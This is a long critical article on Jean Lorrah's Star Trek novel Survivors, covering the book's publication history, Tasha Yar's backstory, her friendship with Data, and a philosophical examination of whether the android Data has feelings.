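# Jean Lorrah's Star Trek novel Survivors: Tasha Yar, Data and an android's feelings

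## What is Survivors, and how did it come to be written?

*Survivors* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Jean Lorrah. It is a tie-in novel, an original story published under licence and set in the world of the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Pocket Books published it in January 1989 as the fourth book in its numbered line of novels about the series. Its heroine is Tasha Yar, a security officer whom the show's writers had already killed off. Her partner in the story is Data, an android who says on television that he has no emotions. Lorrah gave him feelings of some kind, which other characters notice more readily than he does. She wrote him this way when the series had finished only one season and its writers had barely begun to decide what Data was.

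### The series, the android and the security chief

*The Next Generation* ran from 1987 to 1994. Gene Roddenberry, who had created the original *Star Trek* in the 1960s, set the new series about a century after the old one, with a new crew and a new starship Enterprise. The ship belongs to Starfleet, which explores for and defends a union of planets called the Federation. Most of Captain Jean-Luc Picard's crew grew up in comfort, and some have brought their families aboard.

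Data, played by Brent Spiner, is the ship's second officer. A scientist named Noonien Soong built him in his own likeness. Starfleet officers later found him in the rubble of a colony, its only survivor, and he went on to train at Starfleet Academy. Human behaviour often puzzles him, and he would like to be more human. Roddenberry told Spiner that Data would get steadily closer to being human over the series but never quite get there. Later in the series the writers introduced an emotion chip, which gives Data feelings and so implies that he had none before. No script had mentioned such a chip when Lorrah wrote her book.

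Denise Crosby played Yar, the chief of security. The guide Roddenberry's staff gave scriptwriters in March 1987 describes her as coming from a failed colony of renegades. She escaped to Earth in her teens and "worships" Starfleet as the opposite of everything she had known. Viewers saw little of this past except in one early episode, when she briefly hallucinates that she is back on the colony, running for her life. Crosby asked to leave before the first season ended because she was unhappy that the scripts were not developing the character. The m0vie blog's *Star Trek* (2014), a long review of *Survivors*, disputes part of her complaint. It argues that Yar got more attention in the early episodes than several of her colleagues, and that the real problem was that nobody on the staff knew how to write her.

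Fans didn't agree about her either. Fanlore's *Interstat/Issues 121-130* summarises a magazine of readers' letters from those months, in which nearly everyone liked Data but disagreed about almost everything else. One correspondent wrote in February 1988 that Yar was "damned whatever she does", since readers who called her hot-headed would have forgiven the same conduct in a man.

### "The Naked Now" and "Skin of Evil"

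Lorrah built the friendship in her novel on two episodes, one from each end of the first season.

"The Naked Now" aired on October 5, 1987, a week after the pilot. In the episode, an infection that acts like alcohol spreads through the Enterprise by touch. Yar catches it and seduces Data, who tells her he is "fully functional". After the ship's doctor finds a cure, Yar tells Data that their encounter never happened, and the episode ends without anyone asking him what he made of it. Doux Reviews' *Star Trek The Next Generation* (2014) quotes Yar's denial at the top of its review.

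Few people have defended the episode as drama. The Doux reviewer thought it was a mistake to show the characters behaving abnormally while the actors were still struggling to work out how to play them. DeCandido, in *Star Trek*, an episode-by-episode rewatch, gave it 2 out of 10 and said the seduction was the best thing about it. In one draft of the script, by D. C. Fontana, Data turned Yar down. If that version had been filmed, a novelist who wanted to write about the two of them would have had much less to explain.

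"Skin of Evil" followed on April 25, 1988. A shuttle carrying Deanna Troi, the ship's counsellor, crashes on a barren planet, and a pool of black, tar-like matter blocks the rescue party's way to the wreck. This is Armus, a creature made of the evil that an ancient race cast off and left behind. When Yar tries to walk past, Armus throws her backwards and kills her instantly, and the doctor cannot revive her. Roddenberry had argued for the kind of sudden death a security officer might expect. He also argued against killing Armus in return, and in the episode Picard rescues Troi and abandons the creature on its planet.

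The crew then gather for a memorial, where a recorded image of Yar speaks to her senior colleagues one by one. Headhunter's Holosuite Wiki's *Skin of Evil* quotes her telling Data that he sees things "with the wonder of a child", and that this makes him "more human than any of us". Afterwards Data tells Picard that the service has confused him. He is thinking of himself rather than Tasha, because he keeps thinking how empty his life will be without her. He asks whether he has missed the point, and Picard tells him that he has not.

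This short exchange matters more to the novel than anything else in the episode. A viewer can hear it as grief or as a machine's accurate forecast of days without one person, and nothing in the scene rules out the second reading. *Survivors* contains Lorrah's own version of both the death and its aftermath.

### Jean Lorrah before Survivors

Lorrah, born in Ohio in 1940, taught English at Murray State University in Kentucky from 1968 to 2008. SF Encyclopedia's *Lorrah, Jean* divides her fiction into three groups: novels in a series begun by her friend Jacqueline Lichtenberg, her own "Savage Empire" fantasies, and the *Star Trek* books, for which she is perhaps best known. She came to this fiction through fanzines, amateur magazines that fans made and sold to one another. Lorrah recalled in an interview with Darnell, in *Living Star Trek*, that women outnumbered men in that world by about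 ten to one. She went home from her first convention with as many fanzines as her luggage would hold. The next year she returned with a complete draft of a novel, *The Night of the Twin Moons*, which appeared in 1976.

Her stories were about the marriage of the parents of Spock, the best-known officer of the original Enterprise. His mother, Amanda, is human, and his father, Sarek, is from the planet Vulcan, whose people suppress their emotions and try to live by logic. The couple had appeared on screen only twice when Lorrah was writing about them. The fan writer Steven H. Wilson, whom Fanlore's *Jean Lorrah* quotes, remembers that she became known as the expert on the couple and therefore on Vulcan culture. On a writers' panel in 1989, which Fanlore's *Creating Universes* reproduces, Lorrah said that she "fell in love with Sarek" and that the stories came out of questions about a single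 episode, "Journey to Babel". In that episode Sarek hides a heart condition from his wife and says that marrying her had seemed the logical thing to do at the time. Lorrah said the way he treated Amanda "bugged me for years" before she found explanations that satisfied her. Mark Lenard, who played Sarek, eventually read the stories and told her that they had influenced how he played the part in the films.

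Her first two professional *Star Trek* novels, *The Vulcan Academy Murders* (1984) and *The IDIC Epidemic* (1988), also center on intimacy between humans and Vulcans. So by 1988 she had spent more than a decade writing about people who love someone supposedly above emotion. Data looks like a natural next subject for her, though a harder one. A Vulcan has feelings and suppresses them, so the writer only has to let them show. But Data says he has no feelings, so a writer who wants him to love or miss somebody has to decide whether he is wrong about himself.

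### The commission

Lorrah told Darnell that when she first had ideas for professional *Star Trek* novels, publishers would consider them only from established science fiction writers with agents. She built up those credentials first, and even then she did not write a whole book until she had a contract, because a rejected manuscript would only have become fan fiction. Her agent therefore submitted a prospectus for *Survivors*, which she had written while Yar was still a continuing character. It was rejected because "they did not want to establish that much background" for such a character.

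The refusal makes sense because *Star Trek* canon, meaning what counts as having happened in the fiction, consists in practice of the series and the films. Scriptwriters may contradict a novel at any time. In February 1988, a letter-writer in *Interstat* warned fans not to be surprised if Roddenberry ignored what the novelists had written. An episode might have contradicted a paperback about Yar's childhood within weeks of its publication. Memory Alpha's *Survivors* describes the refusal as Pocket's normal policy.

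In both of Lorrah's accounts, the book became possible because Armus had killed Yar, but the accounts differ on who made contact. In the Darnell interview, some thirty years later, Lorrah said that Paramount, the studio behind the series, "contacted my agent and greenlighted the book" a week after Yar died on screen. In *Voyages of Imagination*, a book about *Star Trek* fiction quoted by Memory Alpha, she said that Pocket Books called her directly: "We want that Tasha book now!" Both may be true, since the studio had to approve a novel and the publisher had to buy it, and both calls could have come in the same week. Lorrah does not seem to have reconciled the two accounts anywhere.

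The finished novel almost certainly differs, at least in part, from the prospectus. It includes Yar's death at the hands of Armus, which Lorrah presumably could not have foreseen when she first proposed the story. The Mind Reels' *Star Trek* (2023), another review of the book, places the main adventure between "The Arsenal of Freedom" and "Skin of Evil", two episodes that aired two weeks apart in April 1988. Lorrah therefore set the friendship near the very end of Yar's life.

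Lorrah's working title was *A Question of Security*. *Starlog* magazine printed a cover proof with that title, and it was still listed at the back of *Strike Zone*, the next novel in the line. *Survivors* is the better title, if only because it also covers Data, who came out of a ruined colony as Yar did. The paperback had 253 pages and cost $3.95, and Author Wars' *Survivors* lists a British edition from Titan in the same year at £2.95. (SF Encyclopedia gives 1989 in its account of Lorrah's career and 1988 in its list of her books.) The cover, by Enric, shows Darryl "Dare" Adin in a uniform in the style of the original series. Lorrah invented Adin, a Starfleet officer, as Yar's rescuer and later her lover.

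The jacket copy describes a revolution on a distant human colony called Treva, a merciless warlord, and a president who wants Starfleet's weapons, but doesn't mention an android's feelings. In her introduction, as The Mind Reels paraphrases it, Lorrah maintains that all *Star Trek* is *Star Trek*. Fans had spent the previous year arguing in print over whether the new series deserved the name. Grist, in *Star Trek*, an admiring review of the novel, found the introduction so enthusiastic that he almost gave up before the story started.

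### Writing from one season of television

If Paramount or Pocket approved the book in early May 1988, Lorrah and her editors had about eight months to get it written, edited, printed and into shops. The second season did not begin until that November, so she must have worked almost entirely from the first. The m0vie blog's reviewer points out that the first season's scripts were sketchy and sometimes inconsistent about the characters. In April 1988, the month of Yar's death, a correspondent in *Interstat* had already begged that nobody attempt a *Next Generation* novel yet, because the actors needed time to "create a history in their own minds".

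In a 1995 essay, Lorrah wrote that her rule for writing in someone else's world was to get the characters "as close to the originals as you possibly can". This was difficult with Data in 1988, because the series had not yet established much about him. The clearest evidence about his private life was the episode "The Naked Now", and its influence shows in the novel. Lorrah's Data can report that his programming includes 234 forms of flirtation. The m0vie blog's reviewer now finds this detail slightly surreal but does not hold it against her. The same reviewer thinks Data strangely emotional in places, at least for anyone who knows the later episodes. His way of speaking had not settled either. Bibliotica's *Metamorphosis* (2004), a review of Lorrah's 1990 sequel, welcomes Data finally dropping contractions.

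Reviewers disagree about how well the book still fits *Star Trek* canon. The Mind Reels finds no contradictions, though the novel leaves out Yar's sister, whom the television writers did not invent until 1990. The m0vie blog's reviewer calls much of it out of date, citing Klingons who belong to the Federation and a home colony called New Paris where the later episode has Turkana IV. Memory Alpha's editors reconcile the two names by suggesting that Turkana IV is the planet and that the colony on it may once have had another name. These slips do little damage to the novel, since they concern names and politics and Lorrah could not have avoided most of them.

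Lorrah had much more freedom with Yar than with Data, though. Yar was dead, so Lorrah could give her a childhood, a rescuer and a lover with little risk that a later episode would contradict them. But Spiner would be playing Data throughout the second season as an android who says he feels nothing, so whatever Lorrah let Data feel on Treva had to leave the character unchanged.

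## What happens between Tasha Yar and Data in the novel?

*Survivors* alternates between a mission that Yar and Data carry out on the planet Treva and the story of Yar's past. The first, third and fifth of the twelve chapters cover her girlhood, her time at Starfleet Academy and her first voyage, and the last chapter jumps ahead to her death. The friendship with Data is part of the mission story, but the chapters about her earlier life explain why one encounter with an android so shakes a woman who is brave about nearly everything.

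*Different Identities, Different Voices*, Cranny-Francis's scholarly article on Lorrah's *Star Trek* novels, argues that the narrative comes out of the interaction between the two stories and concerns both Yar and Data. Most of the first season separates the mission from the seduction in "The Naked Now", although the article places them close together, so Data has had months to puzzle over Yar's denial.

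### Yar's past

The book opens on New Paris, a human colony whose government has collapsed, leaving drug lords and gangs in charge. *Natasha Yar*, a biography on Memory Beta, a fan-run encyclopedia of licensed *Star Trek* fiction, gives Tasha's life there in chronological order. Her mother takes a drug called joy dust, so Tasha is born addicted, and her earliest memories are of withdrawal. When she is five, her mother abandons her. An old woman named Yar takes her in for company, teaches her to steal and to find her way through the ruins, and keeps her off the drug. The old woman dies seven years later. Within two days a gang rapes Tasha, who is twelve. She spends the next three years alone, learns to fight with the old woman's knife, and kills men who attack her. Her only companion is a cat she rescued from other children.

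When Tasha is fifteen, another gang kills the cat and captures her, intending to sell her. A landing party from the Starfleet ship Cochrane, led by a security officer named Darryl Adin, or Dare, rescues her. She has never known her surname, so she gives the old woman's.

Some of this comes from the television series, where Yar speaks of drugs on her home world. Memory Alpha traces the gangs and the cat to her brief hallucination in "Where No One Has Gone Before". Some readers think Lorrah handled this material badly. Grist, who came to love the book, found Yar's captors cartoonish and thought the casual talk of "rape gangs" false to anyone who had lived through such a thing. He had the same complaint about the television scripts, where the phrase began.

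Tasha spends two months on the Cochrane, where she receives counselling and comes to worship Dare. He arranges for her care and schooling on Earth. Officials there find that New Paris has seceded from the Federation and try to send her back, but the colony's most powerful drug lord doesn't want her. After three years of study, she enters the Academy on probation. She fails her ethics course because she can't accept, even for the sake of argument, that life is sacred everywhere. Eventually she does well enough on another test to graduate with honors.

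Dare returns to the Academy for a refresher course in Yar's last year, and they fall in love. By Memory Beta's dates, she is about twenty-one. They plan to marry, serve together on one of the new starships that carry families, and have children.

Yar first has to make a training voyage on the Starbound, with Dare as chief of security. During an inventory, she helps discover that someone has sabotaged the ship's hand weapons. Orions, who are often pirates in *Star Trek*, then attack the ship and steal a secret cargo of dilithium, a mineral that starship engines need. They kill every officer except Dare and the doctor. Dare takes command, and Yar, a new graduate, acts as his first officer while the damaged ship makes its way to a starbase. Starfleet arrests Dare there, and a court martial finds him guilty of conspiring with the Orions. He escapes before anyone can take him to a rehabilitation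 facility, believing that Yar framed him, while she believes that he betrayed her and everyone who died.

### The conflict with "Legacy"

The television episode "Legacy", which aired on October 29, 1990, almost two years after the novel came out, gave Yar a different childhood. The Enterprise visits her home planet and meets Ishara Yar, a sister five years younger than Tasha. According to Memory Alpha, crossfire killed both parents just after Ishara's birth, and the people who then looked after the girls disappeared within months. Tasha raised Ishara until Ishara was old enough to join one of the city's armed factions. Ishara stayed when Tasha left at fifteen, and she tells the Enterprise crew that her sister was a coward.

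Very little of this fits the novel. Lorrah's Tasha has a mother who walks away, no sister, and a surname she took from a stranger. Lolly's Library, a Goodreads reviewer, asks how a sister could share an adopted name and blames Lorrah for poor research, but Lorrah wrote the novel before the episode existed. Tasha's rescuers, the crew of the Cochrane, think they have found a long-lost colony, whereas in "Legacy", as DeCandido recounts it, the Federation lost contact with the place only six years earlier.

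In the online review *Legacy*, Lynch (1990) points out that the episode also contradicts "The Naked Now", in which Yar says she was five when she was abandoned. Lorrah had followed the series on this point, and the episode later changed the detail. Lynch knew the novel wasn't canon but still preferred its version "by orders of magnitude".

Memory Beta's editors suggest merging the two histories by having the old woman look after both sisters and the Cochrane arrive to evacuate a Federation delegation. That might even explain the shared surname. But it would spoil the novel, because Tasha's attachment to Dare, and the damage when she loses him, depend on her having nobody when he finds her.

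### The mission to Treva

Treva is a human world that hopes to join the Federation. Its president, Nalavia, asks for help against a rebellion. She says the rebel leaders are warlords who lost power when the planet became a democracy. The Enterprise is busy delivering vital supplies, so Picard sends Yar and Data ahead in a shuttle to investigate. Yar is already doubting herself, because on the previous mission her colleagues had to protect her when she should have been protecting them.

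Nalavia wants Starfleet's weapons, and she shows her visitors broadcasts of rebel atrocities, but some of the details look wrong to them. Data also notices that the adults in the city seem dull while the children seem normal. When he asks a schoolteacher whether she warns her class about intoxicants, she replies with the wording of an advertisement for them. When someone asks Data whether he could flirt with the president, he answers with his line about forms of flirtation.

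Nalavia's opponents then kidnap Yar. Accounts differ over whether the kidnappers answer to Rikan, the warlord who opposes Nalavia, or to the leader of his mercenaries. Yar learns that Nalavia won an election, began suspending civil liberties, and then used the rebellion as a reason to cancel the next vote. She also learns that Dare leads the mercenaries. According to The Mind Reels, a reader could see his return coming from the first chapter. In *Natasha Yar*, Dare orders the kidnapping so that he can explain to her what is happening on the planet.

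Data reaches the same conclusion on his own. He gets into the government's computers and finds that Nalavia's own troops have been committing the atrocities while posing as rebels, and that she is drugging the city to keep it quiet. He joins Yar at Rikan's castle. Helping the rebels is a serious step for both of them, because Starfleet's Prime Directive forbids officers to interfere in other societies. Yar suggests contacting the Enterprise in plain binary code. One of Dare's people objects that any computer can read binary. According to Memory Alpha, she answers that Nalavia's staff will take a while to recognise it, while Picard will know it at once from an earlier adventure.

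Nalavia attacks the castle before the rebels have finished their plan to neutralise the drug. Yar and Data help repel her troops, then join an assault on the capital, where people no longer under the drug's influence are rising against her. When the Enterprise arrives, its crew discover that Nalavia is an Orion agent.

Dare has fought on the right side but is still a fugitive, so Yar arrests him. Data goes through the old evidence and finds that the Orions altered computer records to make Dare look guilty. According to Memory Alpha's notes on the novel, the Starbound's chief engineer had told a group of Orions about the cargo and the route. Starfleet offers Dare his career back, but he turns it down and asks Yar to come with him. In *Natasha Yar*, she chooses to complete her Starfleet career, and they part on good terms. In other tellings, she plans to join him when her tour of duty ends.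 These endings are rather different, though they are compatible if she means to leave Starfleet after one tour.

Few readers admire this plot. Adam, a Goodreads reviewer, got tired of how often the Orions appear, and it is a convenient coincidence that they ruined both Dare and Treva. Grist found the events on Treva interesting enough, but mainly a frame for the flashbacks and conversations.

### Yar and the man who rescued her

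Cranny-Francis reads Yar's history as an "anti-victim narrative", her term for a story in which a woman survives cruelty and deprivation and makes a life of her own. She finds the same pattern in the story of T'Pina, the young woman at the center of Lorrah's *The IDIC Epidemic*, and in novels by Carolyn Clowes and Anne McCaffrey from the same years. Yar is "a hero, not a victim" because she keeps making choices and is eventually able to help Data and the men around her towards a different idea of masculinity from the one that caused her fear. Cranny-Francis acknowledges that fatherly men often help such heroines, but considers it more important that the women then leave those men and lead separate lives.

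Some later readers object to the fatherly Dare. Octavia Cade, a writer who reviewed the book on Goodreads in January 2021, liked its treatment of Data very much but gave it two stars out of five, mainly because of Dare. He rescues Yar, a traumatised child who idolises him, oversees her education, and becomes her lover when she is nearly through the Academy, with nobody else in between. Cade thought this might have been acceptable some decades ago but now "looks horribly like grooming". A reader in 2025 complained that the book shows no awareness of the unequal power between them. Another reader, Scott Williams, disliked hearing Yar called "little kitten" when she is a grown security chief.

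Dare has a partial defence. Yar is an adult when the affair begins, they had been in touch only now and then while she was studying, and nothing suggests that he planned it. But he is the senior officer on her first voyage, while they are engaged, so the inequality doesn't end when she grows up. Cade mostly objects to Lorrah presenting all this as a great romance, and she seems to be right. Cranny-Francis is instead describing what Yar does with the life she has, and Yar's arrest of Dare supports her, since a woman still under her rescuer's spell would have let him go. Cranny-Francis's claim that these heroines leave such men for good is less certain, because it depends on which account of Yar's plans is correct.

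Anika, another Goodreads reader, held both views. In 2014 she called the love story "highly problematic" and Yar's past a checklist of awful things, but gave the book four stars. She had read it at fourteen and had her hair cut like Yar's.

### The friendship with Data

When the mission begins, Data and Yar are colleagues with an embarrassing encounter behind them. Yar has dealt with it by denying it. Data has not been able to do the same, and Grist writes that her words hurt him, though whether an android can be hurt is a separate question. He doesn't protest or avoid her, but keeps trying to work out what the encounter meant and why she won't admit to it.

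The shuttle journey gives Yar and Data time alone to talk, and Grist thinks the book becomes "delightful" at this point. Lorrah uses the journey to fill in Yar's love for Dare, her wariness of men, and her trouble with the Federation's morality. Yar admits to Data that she failed ethics. He is a good person to tell because he didn't grow up with those ideas either and has had to learn how the people around him expect him to behave. Over the course of the book, he comes to take great pleasure in their friendship. Cade, who had never cared much for Data, enjoyed how consistently the two support each other.

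When Dare returns, Data has trouble following what Yar feels about a man she loved, believes to be a traitor, and may have to arrest. According to Cranny-Francis, Yar realises that the night with Data upset her because she feared betrayal, not because he is a machine. Dare was the last man she had let come close to her, and as far as she knew, he had betrayed his ship and then accused her of framing him. After that, any intimacy looked like the start of another betrayal, and it was easiest to declare that there hadn't been any. Seeing that Dare and Data are alike helps her get over this fear. Cranny-Francis describes the good partners in Lorrah's novels as honorable, caring and honest, and counts Data among them.

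Data then does more for Yar than anyone else in the book does after her rescue. He proves that the Orions framed Dare, which shows her that the betrayal never took place and removes the main obstacle between her and Dare. Cranny-Francis says that Data discovers how much Yar means to him while bringing the two of them together. Several readers call this a love triangle, and one of them, M. J., found it an odd one, involving a father figure and an android. But Data never competes with Dare, and he could have left the old records alone if he had wanted to keep Yar on the Enterprise.

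### The last chapter

The final chapter repeats scenes from the episode "Skin of Evil" and adds to them. Armus kills Yar as suddenly as he does on television, but her death means more here because the reader knows about Dare and whatever future she had in mind with him. One Goodreads reader was startled that Lorrah had packed a whole episode into about ten pages. Others, including some who found the fighting on Treva boring, said they cried.

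In Lorrah's most interesting addition, Data questions Picard about the decision to abandon the creature Armus instead of killing it. Picard sees that Data is really asking "whether I acted in revenge, with the same sadism as Armus", and admits that he can't answer. On television only Data doubted himself after Yar's death, but in the novel Picard does too.

Data also hears the farewell that Yar recorded for him, and Grist says that he begins to understand what "family" is as he listens. In Memory Alpha's summary of the on-screen memorial, Yar speaks of having found a family when she addresses Worf, an orphan like herself. Lorrah includes Data in that family too. Yar has also left a message for Dare, whose name Data cleared, and Data takes on delivering it, which means going back to Treva to face him.

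## Does the Data of Survivors have feelings?

When Data takes Yar's last message to Dare, he could be grieving for her or just being reliable. Television viewers can only guess at his feelings from how he behaves, but Lorrah could describe them directly because she wrote parts of the novel from his point of view. The feelings she describes don't quite match Data's opinion of himself.

### Inside Data's mind

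The plainest passages about Data's feelings concern frustration. The m0vie blog quotes one in which the narrator calls frustration "one human experience the android was only too familiar with". Data's design makes him a perfect source of information, and people keep stopping him before he has shown all he can do. Later, the narrator says Data never wished more strongly to be human than "when he needed an outlet for frustration".

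"Frustration" has a thin sense that involves no feeling, as when bad weather frustrates a plan. The first passage nearly fits that sense, since it describes a machine with a function that others won't let it perform. *If a robot is conscious, is it OK to turn it off*, an article in The Conversation that discusses the television Data, suggests that even this might count as suffering. Suppose a damaged limb stops Data from reaching a crewmate he wants to save. He would have preferred to save her and would be better off if he had, so the article calls his situation "nonphenomenal suffering", meaning suffering that doesn't feel like anything. The second passage is harder to read this way, because a blocked goal doesn't need an outlet. If Data needs one, something unpleasant seems to stay with him after the interruption is over.

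Data's hurt at Yar's denial and his pleasure in her friendship are weaker evidence, because Grist is paraphrasing the novel here and Lorrah may have described them more cautiously. Patrick Hayes, a Goodreads reviewer, was impressed that Lorrah gave Data thoughts about emotions that Hayes hadn't found in any other book, episode or film.

The other characters have to judge by what Data does. Yar is cautious: "Still, he acted as if he had feelings." Rikan, the Trevan leader, is much surer and asks Data, "How can you not know, when I know upon one day's acquaintance?" The m0vie blog's reviewer takes Rikan to mean that Data is more human than he realises. Rikan's confidence is weak evidence by itself, since a good imitation of feeling would have convinced him just as quickly.

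His question is more useful as evidence about Data, who must have just said that he didn't know. Adam, the Goodreads reader, complains that when a character tells Data he clearly has feelings, Data doesn't deny it. So Lorrah's Data seems unsure, whereas the television Data says outright that he has no emotions. His doubt contradicts the narrator less than a flat denial would have, if it does at all.

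### Flirtation and attachment

Lorrah also shows Data when he really is running a program. Before saying how many forms of flirtation he has, he explains that he is "programmed in a broad variety of pleasuring techniques". He can count these techniques, he knows where they came from, and he could use them on anyone. According to Grist, they make him more popular with women than Will Riker, the ship's first officer. Adam recalls that Data and Yar get the mission because both can turn down the president's advances, which makes flirting a professional skill on Treva.

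Data reacts quite differently to the name Pinocchio. Riker calls him that as a joke when they first meet, after the wooden puppet who becomes a real boy. Data has to look the name up in the ship's data banks, in a passage that Cranny-Francis quotes from page 129 of the novel. He is "stunned" to find himself compared to the hero of "a story about the magical power of love". He picks out love as the theme, though most people would probably say that *Pinocchio* is about lying or wanting to be real, and he does so privately and unprompted.

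Cranny-Francis thinks this passage may be the best clue to how Lorrah understood Data's struggle to work out what he is. In her reading, when Data investigates what it means to be human, he comes to ask whether he can love his colleagues and close friends such as Yar. She also points out that his programming covers demands like the one Yar made in "The Naked Now". We can therefore infer very little about his feelings from that night. His conduct afterwards is better evidence, because he keeps thinking about one particular woman for months when no one requires it of him.

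A sceptic could reply that loyalty might be a program too. In the later episode "In Theory", Data dates a crewmate, Jenna D'Sora, and writes a program for the relationship. Inverse describes him as imitating romance rather than experiencing it, but adds that Yar's denial affected him far more than D'Sora did. The sceptic is right that outward devotion can't settle whether Data has feelings, but neither can the fact that his devotion was programmed. Much of parents' attachment to their children comes from biology they didn't choose, and nobody thinks the attachment is fake for that reason.

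### Troi's argument

The novel's only formal case for Data's feelings comes from Deanna Troi. She tells Yar to look up the records of his entrance examination for Starfleet Academy. Nobody doubted his intelligence or stamina, she says, but a cadet must be "Not only sapient, but sentient, Tasha. Self-aware. That implies feelings." The Academy turns away computers and robots, and it took Data. Her reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

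1. Starfleet Academy admits only sentient beings.
2. A sentient being is self-aware.
3. A self-aware being has feelings.
4. The Academy admitted Data.
5. Therefore, Data has feelings.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, and no one disputes that Data went to the Academy. The other premises are less secure.

The first shows what the examiners were looking for, but they could have made a mistake. The second-season episode "The Measure of a Man" gives some idea of how they decided. In DeCandido's account, a scientist named Bruce Maddox was the only member of the committee considering Data's application to vote against it, on the grounds that Data was not sentient. So the Academy did consider whether Data was sentient, but it settled the question by a vote. The committee members were in much the same position as Rikan, though they presumably took longer than a day to decide.

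The second premise depends on the word "sentient", which has two meanings. Philosophers usually call a being sentient if it can feel and sapient if it is intelligent. According to Memory Alpha's article on sentience, the original *Star Trek* series generally called intelligent life sapient, but by *The Next Generation* "sentient" had come to mean intelligent, self-aware and deserving of rights. The article describes the newer meaning as an error too well established to undo. Troi begins with the old distinction and then explains "sentient" in the new way.

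This creates a problem for her whichever meaning she intends. If "sentient" means able to feel, Data's admission is strong evidence for her conclusion only if the examiners had some way to detect feelings in an android, and she doesn't mention one. If it means self-aware, the examiners had an easier job, but her whole case then depends on the words "That implies feelings."

This third premise is the weakest. The philosopher in The Conversation distinguishes two senses of "consciousness". Access consciousness is the ability to report, reason and act on information. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like for whoever has it. People with blindsight may say that they see nothing on their left, yet they reliably pick up a pen there when asked. They can use what their eyes take in without experiencing it. The philosopher calls Data "a supersized version of blindsight". The android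 can check his own charge or notice damage to his arm, so he is self-aware in a practical sense, but he might do all of this without feeling anything.

Feeling may also exist without self-awareness. A TV Obsessive writer discussing what gives an android moral standing is confident that a pet cat feels pleasure and pain, but finds it hard to know whether the cat is self-conscious. If either capacity can exist without the other, Troi needs another reason to think Data has both.

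Troi might say that a self-aware being doesn't only monitor its batteries but also understands itself as an individual whose future could go well or badly. Such a being has something to lose, and it is natural to suppose that it would fear losing it. That seems plausible for creatures like us. But a being could also prefer one future to another without dread or hope, as in the example of the crewmate whom Data can't reach. Troi's premise might be true, but she has given Yar no reason to believe it.

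None of this makes her conclusion false. The philosopher's judgment that Data most likely has no phenomenal consciousness is about the television character, who doesn't enjoy the scent of roses or feel pain. In Lorrah's novel, the narrator reports Data's frustration.

It is odd that Troi relies on school records, because she has an inherited ability to sense other people's emotions and could have told Yar if she had sensed any in Data. Lolly's Library, on Goodreads, objects that in the series Troi can't read Data because he has no emotions to read. Another possible explanation is that her ability doesn't work on a mind like his. She also can't read the Ferengi, a species of merchants in the series who plainly have feelings.

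### "The Measure of a Man"

"The Measure of a Man" aired on February 13, 1989, within weeks of the novel's publication. Its writer, Melinda Snodgrass, was a former lawyer who had also written a *Star Trek* novel for Pocket Books. Given the dates, she and Lorrah probably did not borrow from each other.

In the episode, Maddox wants to take Data apart to learn how to build more androids. Data refuses and resigns, but Phillipa Louvois, a Starfleet legal officer, rules that he is Starfleet's property. Picard challenges the ruling at a hearing, where Riker has to argue the other side. Picard asks Maddox what sentience requires, and Maddox lists intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness.

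Entropia's *Data and the nature of sentience* reproduces the exchange that follows. Maddox concedes that Data is intelligent because he can learn, understand and cope with new situations. Picard then asks Data what he is doing. Data replies that he is taking part in a hearing to decide whether he is a person or property, and that his right to choose and perhaps his life are at stake. Picard takes this as proof of self-awareness. He then asks what Data would be if he also met the criterion of consciousness, without trying to prove that he does, and Maddox has no answer.

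The m0vie blog's reviewer says that *Survivors* seems to "preemptively dismiss" this episode, since Troi believes that the Academy settled the matter years ago. But Troi and Picard are trying to prove different things. Both more or less establish that Data is self-aware. Troi then concludes, in three words, that he has feelings, whereas Picard treats consciousness as a separate question and leaves it open. Feeling isn't on Maddox's list, unless consciousness includes it.

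Louvois leaves the question open as well. She says that she doesn't know whether Data has a soul, or whether she has one herself, and rules that he must be free to find out. Memory Alpha notes that she makes no formal finding that he is sentient. Picard has the better argument, mainly because he only has to raise doubt about what Data is. That doubt may be a good enough reason not to dismantle Data, but it doesn't show that he has feelings.

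Snodgrass and Lorrah both considered what might happen if someone built more androids like Data. Maddox wants to send thousands of them into dangerous places instead of humans, and Guinan, who runs the ship's bar, helps Picard see that this would be slavery. In the novel, Yar thinks that each new android would have "a unique personality, born of individual life experience". If she is right, another android with Data's design wouldn't automatically care about her, because Data's attachment came from the time he spent with her.

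Snodgrass also gave Data an attachment to Yar very like the one in the novel. When he expects to leave the Enterprise, he packs a holographic portrait of her. Picard asks about it at the hearing, and at first Data won't answer because he has given his word. Picard tells him Tasha wouldn't mind. In the version on TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*, Data then says, "She was special to me, sir," and adds that they were intimate. DeCandido counts the portrait among the signs of sentiment and memory that Picard uses in Data's defence.

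Data has no practical use for a portrait of Yar, because he presumably remembers exactly what she looked like. He has also kept her secret since her death. Both facts fit the friendship in *Survivors* well, but Picard never asks what Data feels when he looks at her picture.

Riker also brings back the old joke when he switches Data off in front of the court, announcing that "Pinocchio is broken" and that someone has cut his strings. He uses the name to compare Data to a puppet, a comparison that Lorrah's Data had passed over in favor of love.

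### Feeling or projection

The m0vie blog's reviewer asks whether Data is more human than he thinks, or whether "we just project our own humanity on to him". We can't tell from the portrait or from Data's words after Yar's memorial. Rikan may well be projecting. Yar at least has a reason to resist the idea that Data has feelings, since if he had none, her denial couldn't have hurt him.

The narrator also mentions that Data needs an outlet, and this report doesn't depend on a character reading his face correctly. Readers normally take a third-person narrator's statements as true within the story, and there is no real android to check them against. Anyone who still prefers to read Data's feelings as projection has to say that the narrator is projecting too.

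The narration may follow Data's own vocabulary, and he may use words like "frustration", which he learned from humans, for states quite unlike ours. Or Lorrah may have written "stunned" loosely, as people do when they say a computer is struggling. Either explanation could account for a single word, but both are less convincing for the passage about an outlet, because there the narrator gives Data a need that makes him wish he were human. The better reading is therefore that Data does feel frustration.

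The case for love is less direct. If Data has to discover how much Yar means to him, as Cranny-Francis says, she must have mattered to him before he noticed. People find out that they are in love this way, but they rarely doubt that they are frustrated. It is therefore strange that Data knows frustration "only too" well and still doesn't know whether he has feelings.

Lorrah may just have been inconsistent. But Data might also recognise his own states perfectly well and be unsure whether they are what humans call feelings. He has never been anyone else, so he can't compare them with a human's. This is probably the most sympathetic reading of him, and it makes Rikan's question a little unfair.

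### Is this Data too emotional?

Many readers think that Data has feelings in the novel and that he shouldn't. On Goodreads, Lolly's Library calls this the book's worst mistake and finds him most emotional in "his internal musings". Those musings are also the best evidence that he feels anything. Douglas thought that Lorrah wrote Data as if he had received his emotion chip several years early, and Scott Williams pointed out that she had a full season to learn his character from.

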